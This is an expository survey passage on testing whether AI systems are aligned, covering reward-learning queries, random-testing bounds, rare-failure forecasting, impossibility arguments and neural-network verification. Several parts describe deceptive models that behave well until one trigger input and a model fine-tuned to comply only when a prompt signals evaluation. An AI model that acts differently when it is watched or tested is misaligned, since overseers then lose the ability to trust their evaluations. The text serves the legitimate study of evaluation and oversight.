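The two-query test needs an overseer who already knows the right answer. In active reward learning, the observer starts without knowing the agent's reward function and chooses environments that will reveal it. Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can set any transition probabilities, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the allowed error in each reward.

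Their method has two stages:

1. The observer finds the best state by elimination. It pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state.
2. The observer offers the gamble in every remaining state and adjusts each q by binary search. A robot that gambles at q = 0.5 but stays at q = 0.25 values the state at between 0.25 and 0.5.

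With 1,024 states and a precision of 1/1,024, this takes ten environments to find the best state, ten to find the worst and ten for the binary search. An overseer who knows the intended reward can skip the search and test a gamble on either side of the expected value, which takes two environments instead of 30.

Amin and Singh distinguish harmless "representational" ambiguity, such as the choice of units, from "experimental" ambiguity, which experiments in more environments can resolve. But no number of experiments can rule out a constant reward, because every policy is optimal for it. The two-query test can't rule it out either if the robot reports only one optimal policy.

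They also consider an observer who can only put up walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to square x and passes through square y when that adds no steps. It may value only x, or it may also value y a little. The observer changes the walls and finds that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. The observer now knows that the agent values y and roughly how much.

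In simulated mazes of 100 squares, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged at least one square by more than 5 on average. Choosing further mazes to shrink the version space was effective. Picking the maze with the largest guaranteed reduction each time achieves nearly the same reduction as the best possible strategy, using only a logarithmic factor more mazes. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) extended this line of work to agents that face a series of tasks, aiming to generalise to new ones.

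### When the assumptions fail

**Rationality.** The overseer cares about how the robot behaves, but the inequalities test only its reward function. A robot with the intended weights of 3 and −2 passes every question about its reward, but if its planner looks only one puddle ahead, it will still set off for the parcel behind two puddles. A bad planner can also make the wrong reward look right. Weight, reward, value and preference queries all depend on the robot acting on the reward it reports.

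Suppose the delivery robot's reward function also has a weight for waking people up, which the overseer hasn't thought of. If nobody is asleep in any of the test trajectories, this weight is multiplied by zero in every row, so it can't affect whether the robot passes. Features that always occur together are almost as much of a problem. If puddles and darkness appear only together in the test, the questions constrain only the sum of their weights. A robot that penalizes darkness but not puddles could pass, then drive through puddles in a well-lit building.

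With linear rewards, the penalty for one puddle determines the penalty for ten, so two of the robot's answers can determine any number of its choices. If the penalty per puddle can change with the number of puddles, the robot's answers about one and two puddles imply nothing about ten. A neural network that computes a reward from raw images has no short list of weights for the overseer to check this way. The overseer could treat the network's last layer as the features, but would then need to know the intended weight for each one.

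### Asking for explanations

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, addresses the problem of features that always occur together. Its method, REVEALE, has a system explain its reward in a familiar state to try to reveal what it would do in an unfamiliar one.

One example is a self-driving car that learned from recordings in which dogs always crossed the road with a person. At least four rewards fit the data: stopping for people regardless of dogs, stopping only for people with dogs, stopping for people or dogs (the intended reward), and stopping for any object, even a leaf. Under all four, the car would stop for a person walking two dogs, so watching it stop doesn't show which reward it learned. But if the car's explanation gives "dog" very little weight, the tester can predict that it may not stop for a dog on its own.

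The procedure alternates between testing and learning:

1. The system learns a probability distribution over reward functions from pairs of trajectories that a person has ranked, and takes the most probable one.
2. The tester picks states from the training data. For each, the system reports its reward and how much each feature contributed.
3. If the tester rejects an explanation, the tester supplies the correct one or compares it with an explanation from another reward function that fits the data.
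4. The system rules out the reward functions that conflict with this feedback and repeats the test, until its explanations all pass.

One of the explanations they use is the gradient, which measures how much the reward changes when each feature changes slightly. For a linear reward, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single exact explanation reveals the entire reward and amounts to a weight query. A saliency map shows only the size of each change, not its sign. With five features, up to 2⁵ = 32 sets of weights fit the same map, including the intended weights with every sign reversed.

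A tester who can only say which of two gradient explanations is better needs more explanations. If the explanations are random, each comparison halves the remaining set of reward functions on average, so seven comparisons remove about 99% of the set. Mahmud and colleagues point out that real explanations may not be random.

The tests used five small simulated domains where conditions changed after training. The table gives each system's average reward in the new conditions. "Ranked" means that the tester compared pairs of explanations.

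| Domain | Trajectories only | Ranked gradients | Ranked saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water in new places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Dogs without people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Lava, absent from training | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing road routes | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Coins and enemies in new colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

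Accuracy stopped improving at 128 trajectories from the same source for linear rewards and at 1,024 for neural networks. Gradient explanations brought the system close to the best possible reward in four of the five domains. Saliency maps worked well for identifying which feature mattered, but in the dog domain they led to worse results than no explanations, because the system learned that dogs were important without learning whether to avoid them.

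The averages hide some failures. With ranked gradients, the worst run in the coin domain earned 17.7 rather than 29.3. The coin and road domains used neural networks, where a gradient describes the reward only near one state. The tester must also know what a correct explanation looks like, which is harder than knowing what the car should do.

Mahmud and colleagues criticise value alignment verification because it can detect a misaligned reward but not correct it. This criticism is fair, since the method was designed as a test. They also say it can't verify performance in novel situations. This applies to a test built from familiar trajectories, but not to the two-query test, because the overseer constructs new environments for it.

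### Recent work

Much of the later research helps robots learn the right reward instead of testing whether they have learned it. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, treat "machine testing" as the complement of their own problem, in which a teacher picks the most informative feedback for a learner. Even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, so their algorithm first chooses environments that constrain the reward in different ways, then picks informative feedback that takes little effort to give within each. For the same budget, it led to much lower regret in held-out environments than teaching that spread its effort uniformly.

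The same work compares kinds of feedback. With only five queries, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because one demonstration implies that the chosen action beats every alternative. With unlimited queries, comparisons between trajectories did best, because they can cover pairs that no optimal robot would produce. An overseer who writes a test faces a similar choice, but must make the learner's constraints strict to exclude the zero reward.

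Two other approaches relax the assumption that there is a single reward that the robot either has or lacks. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over a language model's objectives as the first stage of a three-stage audit, with experiments on toxicity and helpfulness. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua ask whether a system that meets a sample of requirements will also meet unseen ones from the same distribution. Their guarantee doesn't require a true reward function, but it doesn't establish that the distribution captures what people want. Tests as exact as those in the 2021 work remain scarce, and Brown still listed "unit tests for reward and policy alignment" as a research goal in slides from 2025.

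All these methods can go wrong if the answer key is wrong. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that people's feedback can reflect what they believe about an environment as well as what they want from it. Someone who wrongly thinks the route with two puddles is dry will say the robot should take it. The overseer would then record the second row of Δ as (1, 2) instead of (−1, −2), and the robot with exactly the intended weights would fail the test.

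## Random testing and what it lets an overseer conclude

The test for a robot's reward weights is short because the overseer assumes so much about the robot. Random testing requires almost no assumptions about the system, but if the system passes every test, the overseer can conclude only that its error rate is probably low on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

### The basic bound

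Suppose a system gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of inputs from the test distribution. It passes one random test with probability less than 1 − ε. If the overseer draws n inputs independently, the chance that it passes every test is less than

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

This is at most δ when

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

After ln(1/δ)/ε random tests without a failure, the overseer can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that the error rate is at most ε. For an ε of one in a million and a δ of 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the overseer needs about 3 million tests. The system must be final before the overseer draws the tests, or the developer could train it to pass those particular ones.

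The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how many inputs are possible or how large the hypothesis class is. But random testing can't rule out a deceiver that errs less often than ε, like the addition model that made one mistake in 3.1 million examples.

Whether one error in a million is acceptable depends on how much people use the system. Over a billion uses, it means 1,000 errors.

| Goal over a billion uses | Highest acceptable error rate | Tests needed (δ = 0.05) |
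|---|---|---|
| At most 1,000 errors on average | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| At most one error on average | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| At most a 5% chance of any error | 1 in 20 billion | 58 billion |

δ limits the chance that a bad system passes, not the chance that a system that passed is bad. If δ is 0.05 and a developer submits 100 systems that all err too often, up to five will pass on average, and every system that passes will be bad.

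### Testing one proposal after another

When a developer retrains a rejected system and submits it again, the system gets another chance to pass by luck. If 20 bad systems each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Angluin avoids this by making each test longer than the last. In place of the i-th equivalence query, the learner draws

qᵢ = (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)/ε

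fresh random examples. A proposal with an error rate above ε passes the i-th test with probability at most e^(−εqᵢ) = δ/2ⁱ. The chance that any bad proposal ever passes is therefore at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which never exceeds δ however many rounds there are.

With the same ε and δ as before, the first proposal needs 3.7 million tests, the tenth 9.9 million and the hundredth 72 million. Other schedules also work, provided the chances of failure add up to at most δ. For example, allowing a δ/(i(i + 1)) chance of failure in round i reduces the number of tests for the hundredth proposal to about 12 million.

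This kind of testing is useful when nobody can answer an equivalence query. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) gives the example of an analyst who wants to know which files a program accepts but has only the compiled program. The analyst can run it on any file, but nobody can tell them whether a model of it is exactly right. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) applies Angluin's schedule to Sancus, a security architecture, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a learned model behaves exactly like the real system.

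Being approximately right can be far easier than being exactly right. Identifying a secret string of n bits can take 2ⁿ − 1 equivalence queries, but Angluin shows that a number of random examples proportional to n is enough for an approximately correct answer. If the secret string appears among the examples, the learner proposes it. Otherwise, the learner proposes any string that hasn't appeared, which is nearly always wrong. This guess still has a low error rate, because a string likely to appear would probably have appeared already, so the learner can meet the statistical standard without identifying the secret string.

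### When a few random points are enough

Random testing can come close to proving exact equivalence if no two members of the hypothesis class agree on almost all inputs. Polynomials of limited degree have this property.

Let f and g be different polynomials of degree at most d. If we choose a value for each variable at random from a finite set of numbers S, the chance that f and g agree at that point, which would hide the difference, is at most d/|S| by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, where |S| is the number of values in S. With one variable, this holds because f − g is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, so it has at most d roots. Induction extends the bound to any number of variables.

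For example, (x + y)² and x² + y² differ by 2xy, which is zero only if x or y is zero. If S contains the whole numbers from 0 to 99, the two expressions agree at 199 of the 10,000 possible points, just under the lemma's limit of 2 in 100. For polynomials of degree 20 and a million possible values, one random point misses a difference with probability at most 1 in 50,000. Three independent random points all miss it with probability at most 8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

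If the values match at all three points, the overseer can be almost certain that the polynomials are identical everywhere, even outside S. This conclusion depends on the degree limit. For any number in S, the product of (x − s) over every other member s is zero on all of S except that number. Adding this product to f creates a deceiver of degree |S| − 1. A low limit excludes it, but a high enough limit allows it, much as one extra gate did for threshold circuits. An overseer of a large neural network has no comparable limit to rely on.

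### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced the burden of random testing long ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

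Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so observing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the decline in the failure rate. In one program, that rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extend this trend and calculate that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

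Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving the rarer ones. For a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A developer who retrains a model after each counterexample can expect the same pattern. Fixes can also introduce new faults, and retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere, so a clean record from before retraining doesn't carry over.

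Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But showing that joint failures are this rare takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails this rarely. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

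Littlewood and Strigini also work out what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another s hours is

t/(t + s).

A thousand hours of testing without a failure give even odds of another thousand without one. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after such a test essentially has to believe, before the test starts, that the system will run that long. A developer's good record is not enough to justify that belief, since even ten successes in ten attempts give a development method only an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time, by the same kind of calculation.

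Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Language models have a similar advantage, since a developer can run many copies at once, but someone still has to judge the answers. At one answer per second without a break, a single judge would need five weeks for 3 million answers and 95 years for 3 billion.

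### Forecasting failures from near misses

A pass/fail test doesn't measure how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information to predict future failures. A language model's output is partly random, so each query has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still produce the behaviour one time in a million. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for each test query, then use the ten highest estimates to extrapolate how the maximum will grow as the number of queries increases.

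The forecast is based on the assumption that if p is the highest probability among n queries, −ln p falls by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose −ln p is 16 for 100 queries and 12 for 1,000. It has fallen by a quarter, so the forecast is 9 for 10,000 queries and 6.75 for 100,000. This means p rises from about one in nine million for 100 queries to about one in 850 for 100,000.

The researchers tested this on queries that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries.

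Developers could use such forecasts to find out with little testing that a model isn't ready. A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence, because the method needs failures to become gradually more likely from one query to the next. A deceptive model that behaves perfectly until it receives one particular input produces no near misses, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

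### When use differs from testing

The basic bound has the same limitation. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, an error rate of ε in testing becomes at most cε in use. Suppose a chatbot passes 3 million random tests, 300 of them about chemistry, and a company then releases it as a chemistry tutor. Chemistry questions are now 10,000 times as common, so the bound on the error rate rises from one in a million to 1%, the same bound that the 300 chemistry tests would give on their own.

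If testing leaves out a kind of input, such as CoinRun levels with the coin moved, no value of c is large enough. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software. An operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and they knew of no way to predict it at one site from tests at another.

### Optimisation looks for errors

Optimisation can change the distribution even when the users and their questions stay the same. Suppose a reward model scores a language model's outputs, and one output in 10,000 is bad but gets the highest score. An overseer who tests 1,000 random outputs has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Suppose the deployed system then generates N outputs and returns the one with the highest score (best-of-N). The chance that at least one of the N outputs is such an error is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ.

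| Outputs to choose from | Chance of returning a wrongly scored one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% |

The reward model is equally accurate in every row. To keep the chance of an error at 1% when choosing from 10,000 outputs, the error rate would have to be about one in a million. Confirming that takes about 3 million tests, compared with 30,000 for an error rate of one in 10,000.

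Reinforcement learning can apply even more optimization pressure, because it trains a system to produce high-scoring outputs more often. If the system learns to produce a bad output that was wrongly given a high score every time, it loses all the value a good output would have had. A reward function can therefore have a very low average error on test data and still lead to high regret.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies when a learner can reliably choose an acceptable response to a prompt. In this setting, every response is either acceptable or not, and a base model gives an acceptable response to any prompt with at least some fixed probability p. The learner sees training prompts with k responses each and is told which responses are acceptable. For a new prompt, it must pick an acceptable response from k candidates with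 probability at least 1 − ε.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class of possible rewards is learnable in this sense if and only if its "alignment dimension" is finite. The definition uses pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A class "shatters" d such pairs if, for every one of the 2ᵈ ways to choose a winner in each pair, some reward in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs.

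The learner compares every pair of candidate responses and returns the response with the most wins. Suppose B responses are unacceptable and the learner correctly judges every pair with one acceptable and one unacceptable response. Each acceptable response then wins at least B times, while an unacceptable one wins at most B − 1 times because it can beat only other unacceptable responses. The learner therefore returns an acceptable response.

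For p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the proof uses 53 candidates, which form 1,378 pairs. Keeping the total risk from wrong comparisons at 0.5% requires an error rate below four in a million on a random pair, so even modest selection requires a very accurate comparison.

A learner may be able to choose well without knowing the reward. In one example, each of infinitely many prompts has two possible responses. The first is always acceptable, and the second is acceptable on some unknown set of prompts. No finite sample reveals that set, but the alignment dimension is 0. The learner picks the first response whenever it is among the candidates. If only the second appears, that response is probably acceptable, because the base model is likely to produce at least one acceptable response in enough attempts.

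A learner that first fits a reward to the data and then optimises it can fail on the same example, because a reward that accepts the second response on every unseen prompt fits the training data perfectly. A learner that optimises this reward may choose the second response even where it is unacceptable. The theorem assumes that new prompts and responses come from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't remove the problem of changing distributions. It also requires the true reward to belong to the class.

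### Sampling requirements as well as inputs

An average over ordinary inputs can also hide failures in rare but important situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua address this weakness of random testing with Aligned-PAC, a framework in which the overseer samples requirements as well as inputs. Each requirement, which they call a proxy, consists of a way to score mistakes, a distribution of inputs and a limit on the average score.

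One requirement for a self-driving car might be that it closely imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another that it rarely crashes in hazardous situations. Hazards are rare in a random sample of driving, so a car that handles them badly can still have a good average score. If hazards have their own requirement, good driving elsewhere can't make up for failing it.

To test a finished system, the overseer draws requirements at random, tries each on fresh random inputs, and concedes only if the system stays within every limit. If scores run from 0 to 1, the overseer needs

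- 2 ln(1/δ)/ε requirements, and
- ln 2/(2m²) inputs for each, where m is a margin of tolerance.

If the system passes, the overseer can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that the system exceeds the limit by more than m on at most a fraction ε of all requirements. This is the basic bound with a factor of 2, because testing the inputs for one requirement reveals a violation that large at least half the time.

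For ε = 1%, m = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the overseer needs to test 600 requirements with 35 inputs each, or 21,000 inputs in total. But a margin of 0.1 is very loose for crashes, since a car could exceed its permitted crash rate by ten percentage points and still count as acceptable. Reducing the margin to 0.001 raises the total to about 208 million inputs. Detecting rare errors within a requirement still takes as many inputs as it did before.

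The test is designed to catch bad systems, and an unlucky sample may cause it to fail a good system that performs exactly at the limit. An overseer needs more data to estimate how much worse a system does on new requirements than on those used in training. To estimate this gap to within ε, the overseer needs a number of new requirements that grows as 1/ε² in the worst case, rather than 1/ε.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a developer must train on before a system will meet unseen ones. They also warn that a large collection of near-duplicate requirements may leave much of the objective untested. They suggest having an AI agent propose requirements and look for missing ones, but the agent may miss the same cases as the system under test. If both miss the case of a dog crossing the road alone, a self-driving car can pass every requirement and still fail to stop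 for the dog.

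## Arguments that no finite test can certify alignment

A system that passes a random test may still make errors too rare for the test to find. Some researchers go further and argue that no practical procedure can certify alignment. Agarwal (2026) gives two arguments for this in *No Certificate for Alignment*. The informational argument is that a finite number of answers never contains enough evidence. The computational argument is that working out whether a system is aligned takes too long, even for an overseer who has all the evidence.

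Both arguments concern a verifier, a procedure that examines a system and declares it aligned or misaligned. Agarwal considers three properties that an overseer would want a verifier to have:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal's "trilemma" is that a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three.

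### The informational argument

1. A tractable verifier has time for only a finite number of queries.
2. For any finite set of queries, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same answers to all of them.
3. A verifier that receives the same answers from both systems must reach the same verdict on both.
4. If it certifies both, it is unsound. A sound verifier must therefore reject both, including the aligned one, so it is incomplete.

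As with certificates, choosing queries in response to earlier answers doesn't help.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a similar theorem and lists this premise as one of its assumptions, stating that two hypotheses about a system agree on every interaction in the test and differ elsewhere. The proof is then short, because both hypotheses predict the same test data, so no rule for interpreting the data can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as "not intended as a universal impossibility result".

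Such twins are the same thing as deceivers, so whether they exist depends on the hypothesis class. Some classes have none that matter, including the one in Agarwal's example.

### One query at 0.05

In the example, inputs are numbers from 0 to 1. A system with threshold θ answers 1 if the input is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it answers 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05.

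Agarwal compares an aligned system with threshold 0.04 and a misaligned one with threshold 0.06. They differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a verifier that tests no inputs in that interval can't tell them apart. But an overseer who knows the boundary is 0.05 can test 0.05.

| Threshold | Answer at 0.05 | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1 | Yes |
| Exactly 0.05 | 0 | Yes |
| Above 0.05 | 0 | No |

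An overseer who certifies every system that answers 1 never certifies a misaligned one, and wrongly rejects only the system whose threshold is exactly 0.05. More queries wouldn't allow the overseer to certify that system, because one with a very slightly higher threshold would give the same answers. Agarwal's theorem is therefore true of this class, but only because of a single system out of infinitely many. If the systems also answer 1 when the input equals the threshold, this exception disappears, and one query is sound, complete and tractable. The sound and complete procedure that Agarwal lists for this example is to query every rational number from 0 to 1, which would take forever.

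Agarwal also proves a lower bound that seems to contradict this, but it applies to an overseer who chose the queries without knowing the standard they were supposed to test. The proof fixes n queries first and then places the boundary in the middle of the widest gap between them. A sound verifier then wrongly rejects an interval of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. For example, with nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the boundary at 0.05, every aligned system gives the same answers as some misaligned ones, so a sound verifier has to reject all the aligned systems.

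Agarwal's proof also needs one twin to be aligned and the other misaligned, but the stated assumption requires only that their alignment scores differ. Systems with thresholds of 0.02 and 0.03 can agree on a whole test and have different scores, but both are aligned, so certifying both does no harm.

Agarwal defends the assumption by arguing that if a finite test could settle alignment, alignment would amount to passing the test. This doesn't follow, because the standard in the example covers infinitely many inputs, yet one answer can settle whether a system meets it. That is possible because each system in the class has a single threshold, which links its answers on different inputs. The two-query test of a robot's reward works for a similar reason.

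### The reply that real model classes are rich

A defender of the informational argument can reply that neural networks are nothing like thresholds. Santos-Grueiro argues that for a system as complex as a large language model, any finite set of observations typically leaves many hypotheses open. The theorems about extra gates and attention heads support this when the hypotheses include every function an architecture can represent. As an example, Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model to comply when its prompt explicitly signals an evaluation.

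This is a good reply to an overseer who sees only the system's answers and knows only its architecture, but it is weaker against one who has evidence about what training tends to produce. Santos-Grueiro allows for this by assuming that no inductive bias or other constraint fixes the system's behaviour outside the test. Nobody has yet established a constraint that strong for a large language model, so the second premise is hard to deny for current models.

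### What reading the weights changes

The third premise is easier to challenge. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that takes the system itself as input, but the proof treats the verifier as if it had access only to the system's answers. Two networks that behave differently on even one input must have different weights. In the threshold example, a verifier that can read θ can compare it with 0.05 without making any queries.

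*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves lower bounds on the error of an evaluator who sees only a model's answers, for cases where users often encounter situations that the evaluation barely sampled. It also proves that an evaluator who can probe the model's internals can achieve an error below those bounds with a limited number of samples.

Neural-network verification uses the weights to prove that a network has some property on every input in a region. A very small network from Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, shows how this can work. The network takes two numbers, x and y, and has three ReLU units, each of which outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

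- u₁ = ReLU(0.33x + 0.2y)
- u₂ = ReLU(−0.1x + 1.13y)
- u₃ = ReLU(1.03x − 1.03y)

The network's output is 0.24u₁ + 0.84u₂ + 0.97u₃ + 0.07. For the inputs 3 and 2 it is 3.049, and for 4 and 9 it is 9.026, so the network seems to return roughly the larger input. Suppose an overseer wants the output to be within 0.1 of the larger input for all inputs from 0 to 10.

Each unit is either on or off. Within a region where no unit switches, the network is a linear function, and so is its error.

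| Region | Output minus the larger number |
|---|---|
| y is at least x | 0.07 − 0.0048x − 0.0028y |
| y is between 0.0885x and x | 0.07 − 0.0057x − 0.0019y |
| y is below 0.0885x | 0.07 + 0.0783x − 0.9511y |

A linear formula takes its largest and smallest values at the corners of a region. These three regions have five corners. The error is at most 0.07 at four of them, but at the fifth, where x is 10 and y is 0, the network outputs 10.853, which is a counterexample. A random input would have had about a 4% chance of exposing the fault. The same calculation proves that the network is accurate enough whenever y is at least 0.0885x, so a few checks cover infinitely many inputs.

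### The computational argument

The difficulty is that the number of regions can grow very quickly. A network with 300 inputs and 300 ReLU units can have 2³⁰⁰ regions, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Agarwal's computational argument runs as follows:

1. A verifier that is both sound and complete gives the right verdict on every system in the class.
2. For ReLU networks, reaching the right verdict is NP-hard. For systems that can run any program, no algorithm always reaches it.
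3. So, unless P = NP, a sound and complete verifier of ReLU networks is not tractable. For systems that can run any program, it does not exist.

The claim about ReLU networks rests on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying linear specifications, such as the tolerance of 0.1 above, is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but unless P = NP, no method finds one quickly in every case. Agarwal extends the claim to any property that some systems have and others lack, but this is too broad. For example, some ReLU networks answer yes when every input is zero and others don't, and one query settles which kind a given network is.

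Agarwal also describes the two arguments as independent, so that the informational one would hold even if P = NP, but this is true only for verifiers restricted to queries. If P = NP, a verifier that reads the weights could check linear specifications in polynomial time and be sound, complete and tractable, so for such a verifier the trilemma depends entirely on the computational argument.

### Giving up one property

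Each pair of properties is available to an overseer who gives up the third.

| Properties kept | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and completeness | Exact solvers, such as Reluplex and Marabou | Running time can grow exponentially |
| Soundness and tractability | Bound propagation | Some aligned systems go uncertified |
| Completeness and tractability | Certifying every system | Misaligned systems pass |

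Agarwal also puts proxy scores, such as those from a reward model, in the last row. That placement is accurate only if every aligned system scores well enough to pass.

Bound propagation calculates a range for each unit separately and combines the ranges. In Bollig's network, with inputs from 0 to 10, u₁ is at most 5.3, u₂ at most 11.3 and u₃ at most 10.3. Combining these gives an upper limit of 20.8 on the output. The limit is correct but loose, because no single input drives all three units to their maximum. The output never exceeds 10.853, but an overseer could not use this method to prove that it stays below 11.

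Agarwal tested bound propagation on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of that region and was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but it mostly reflects the use of a method that needs little computation. With two inputs, 32 units divide the input space into at most 529 pieces, few enough to check exactly. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may fail somewhere in the region, in which case the method was right not to certify it.

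Even an exact solver needs a specification. Bollig points out that it is extremely hard to define mathematically whether a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a neural network. Verification therefore tends to cover narrower properties, for example that small changes to an image don't completely change its classification.

### Rice's theorem and finite machines

For systems that can run any program, Agarwal relies on Rice's 1953 theorem, which concerns yes/no questions about what a program computes. Unless the answer is the same for every program, no algorithm can answer such a question correctly for all of them.

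*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a program that contradicts its verifier. The program runs a copy of the verifier on its own code. The verifier is wrong either way, because the program gives a misaligned answer if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned".

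Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. A deterministic machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so after 2ᵐ steps it has either stopped or started to repeat itself. An overseer could in principle run it that long and learn everything it will ever do on a given input. Melo and colleagues note that a network with a fixed input size of L bits has only 2ᴸ inputs to check. Agarwal accepts that Rice's theorem doesn't cover language models with a fixed context window and finite precision, and relies on NP-hardness for those models instead.

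A finite set of prompts can still be too large to test exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Shortcuts exist for some models, but none works quickly for all of them. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies how hard it is to decide whether a transformer accepts any input. An overseer would face this problem when checking that a model never gives a particular answer.

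| Transformers considered | Deciding whether any input is accepted |
|---|---|
| Unlimited input length and precision | Impossible in general |
| Limited input length | Possible, but at least NP-hard |
| Fixed precision, any input length | Possible, but provably not in polynomial time |

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each attention head reads only one position. Such a transformer can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, a number with 309 digits when N = 10, while its size grows only polynomially with N. The shortest input it accepts can be about as long as the number it counts to, so a counterexample may exist that is too long for anyone to write down. An exact equivalence query asks whether two of these transformers accept the same inputs. In the worst case, answering it is as hard as deciding whether one of them accepts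 any input at all.

### Rulebooks for checking programs

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies computability theory to AI agents that write and submit programs. A gatekeeper must decide whether each program may run. It has the rules, the code and unlimited time, so the difficulty does not come from missing information.

The gatekeeper uses one rulebook to identify permitted programs and another to identify forbidden ones. Every entry must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle asks whether the rulebooks can cover every program correctly.

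| Rule | Can a rulebook identify every violator? | Can a rulebook identify every complier? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |

If a program performs the forbidden action, running it long enough will reveal this. But suppose a program checks the even numbers greater than 2 in order and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote. The program did nothing wrong in a test that covered every such number up to about two million.

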